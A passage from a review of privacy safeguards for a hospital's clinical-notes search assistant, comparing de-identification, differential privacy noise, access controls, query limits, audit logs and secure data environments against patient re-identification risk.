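| Language model, then noise, best result | 0.45 | 0.33 |

The best results with noise came at epsilons of 512 or 1,024. At an epsilon of 8, the noise removed so much clinical content that the researchers could not train the second classifier. These epsilons apply to each word, so the epsilon for a whole note would be far higher.

Only combining a language model with noise kept leakage below 10% of identifiers, and Miranda and colleagues recommend this approach for sharing notes. With noise from RANTEXT alone and a high epsilon, about three-quarters of identifiers leaked. The noise was needed because the language models missed many identifiers. GPT-4o, the best of them, found only 569 of 879 and wrongly removed 4,848 other items.

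With so few notes, the usefulness scores are rough. The first classifier scored exactly the same in 16 of the 48 settings with noise, which suggests that it often learned nothing and gave a default answer. The loss of usefulness is still too large to dismiss, and word-level noise looks unsuitable for a clinical index. The human annotators had also treated rare diseases and their treatments as identifiers to remove. Removing them protects patients like the 47-year-old woman, but a clinician could no longer find her case.

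### Limiting who can search, and how much

Access limits can preserve the rare cases. Guan and colleagues describe MediRAG, a system in which one set of rules determines whether a user may search a hospital's records and another filters the documents by the user's organisation, role and department. The system blocks anything the rules don't explicitly allow.

Applying the filter before the search ranks any passages is safer. If the software removes forbidden passages afterwards, a user may see three results instead of five and conclude that something relevant is hidden.

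Permissions for individual patients need a different design from those for ordinary charts. A hospital can usually limit a chart to the staff treating the patient, but nobody who uses the assistant is treating the past patients in its index. The hospital can exclude patients who have opted out and hide staff members' own patient records from their colleagues. Applying these exclusions requires the key that links codes to people, so a separate service should hold the key and send the search software only the codes to leave out.

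A limit on the number of questions mainly prevents someone from copying the whole store. If each question returns five passages, a script that asks one question a second could in principle reach all 200,000 patients in about 11 hours. With a limit of 40 questions a day, the same script would need at least 1,000 days. The limit does not stop the woman's colleague, who may need only one question.

Audit logs can catch some of these targeted searches afterwards, such as when someone repeatedly asks about a rare combination that matches none of their current patients. Someone has to review the logs, and the hospital has to protect them as carefully as the index. An agreement not to re-identify patients discourages deliberate attempts but can't prevent accidental recognition. It can also require users to keep what they learn to themselves and report any identifiers they notice, as agreements with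 research data services usually do.

### The case for secure data environments

A secure data environment combines many of these limits. Ford and colleagues compare it to a reference library rather than a lending library. UK environments follow the "Five Safes", principles covering the data, projects, people, settings and outputs. Researchers need training and an approved project, and they and their employers sign an access agreement. The operator can block outside datasets and checks results before they leave the environment.

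South London and Maudsley, a mental health provider that serves an area of about 1.3 million people, has run such a system for more than 15 years, and the data have supported over 300 publications. A patient-led committee reviews every research application. Anyone who wants to use text to develop software must state how much they need, why, and how long they will keep it.

Ford and colleagues estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities:

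P(re-identification) = P(missed identifier) × P(attacker recognises it) × P(attacker gains access)

They put the sensitivity of the best detection tools at 0.97 to 0.99, so the first probability is small. They consider the second close to zero if surrogates hide the missed names, and the third close to zero because of the screening. They also cite a review that found only six published re-identification attacks on health data. Only one involved data de-identified to an existing standard, and it re-identified about 13 people in 100,000.

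This is good evidence that re-identification from controlled research data is uncommon, but weaker evidence that the risk from text is very low, because none of the six attacks involved clinical text. Ford and colleagues also mention a US study that found no re-identification or harm after breaches of more than 90 million health records, but most of those records came from internal servers or emails and may have included patients' names. Ford and colleagues know of no re-identification from shared UK health data or from MIMIC-III, but someone who recognises a neighbour in a set of notes has little reason to report it. Some of the review's authors are affiliated with the two organisations it presents as examples of good practice.

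The formula also doesn't account for the woman's colleague, because it covers only missed identifiers. The same review lists unique sequences of events as another route to re-identification. The sensitivity figures are also for single identifiers, not whole patients.

### When a language model can read and combine the notes

Ford and colleagues argue that an attacker who relies on unusual details can pursue only one person at a time. Language models weaken that argument because they can extract these details from every note and compare them with a list of people with little effort, though the attacker still needs both the notes and the list. A secure data environment that runs its own model, blocks web access and keeps out other datasets would stop most of these attacks, so the review's judgment probably still holds there. However, a researcher could still recognize a friend or relative from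 what they already know about them.

The judgment does not apply to the fictional hospital's assistant. The hospital's clinicians have logins as part of their jobs, so the third probability is no longer near zero. If only one attacker in 1,000 would have got into a secure environment, giving all 1,000 access raises the estimate a thousandfold. Most of the research that Ford and colleagues describe turns text into tables for statistical analysis, and people read little of the text itself, while the assistant is meant to show people individual cases. The staff who check a researcher's results before release could not check thousands of answers a day.

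A hospital could adopt part of this approach by having the assistant read the notes inside a closed system and normally return only a summary of at least 11 similar patients. A clinician who needed an individual case would have to give a reason, which the system would record. Someone could still learn about a patient by comparing two summaries that differ only by that patient, but far fewer people would read the woman's notes.

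### Comparing the safeguards

Researchers have tested these protections unevenly. Bodea and colleagues scored access control 0.65 out of 1 for attention and 0.17 for maturity. Differential privacy for source documents scored 0.50 for attention and 0.27 for maturity. Synthetic data scored 0.12 for attention and 0.67 for maturity, but the maturity score rests on a single paper. They found no experiments that applied several protections in sequence, so the table only has evidence for each protection used alone.

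| Safeguard | Whom it stops | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing identifiers and adding surrogates | People who rely on names or record numbers | Hand checks and some damaged clinical facts | Strong for names, weak for distinctive medical histories |
| Synthetic notes without a formal guarantee | People looking for exact names and dates | Invented or missing clinical details | Weak; tests mostly count identifiers |
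| Private synthetic index | Users, model providers and anyone who copies it, if the originals are kept elsewhere | Rare conditions largely disappear | Moderate for common conditions, but tested on invented records at a loose epsilon |
| Differentially private answers | Users who see only the answers | Less accurate answers and a budget that runs out | Moderate; few medical tests |
| Noise on every word of the notes | People looking for identifiers, if a language model removes most of them first | Most of the clinical usefulness | Weak; 102 Dutch notes |
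| Noise on embeddings | Someone who obtains only the embeddings | Some loss of search quality | Moderate for short texts, untested on long notes |
| A local model, or a local filter on what is sent | Remote model providers | Hardware, and sometimes weaker answers | Strong if nothing leaves; moderate for filters |
| Permissions and filtering before search | Users outside the permitted roles | Setup, upkeep and some missed cases | Established practice, seldom tested in RAG |
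| Limits on questions | Users who try to copy the index | Interruptions for heavy users | Simple arithmetic, little testing |
| Audit logs and agreements | Users and providers who fear being caught | Staff time, and logs that need protection | Weak; depends on deterrence |
| Secure data environment | Outsiders, and approved users who want to take data away | Slow approval, poorly suited to urgent care | Long record without known incidents, but no direct test with language models |
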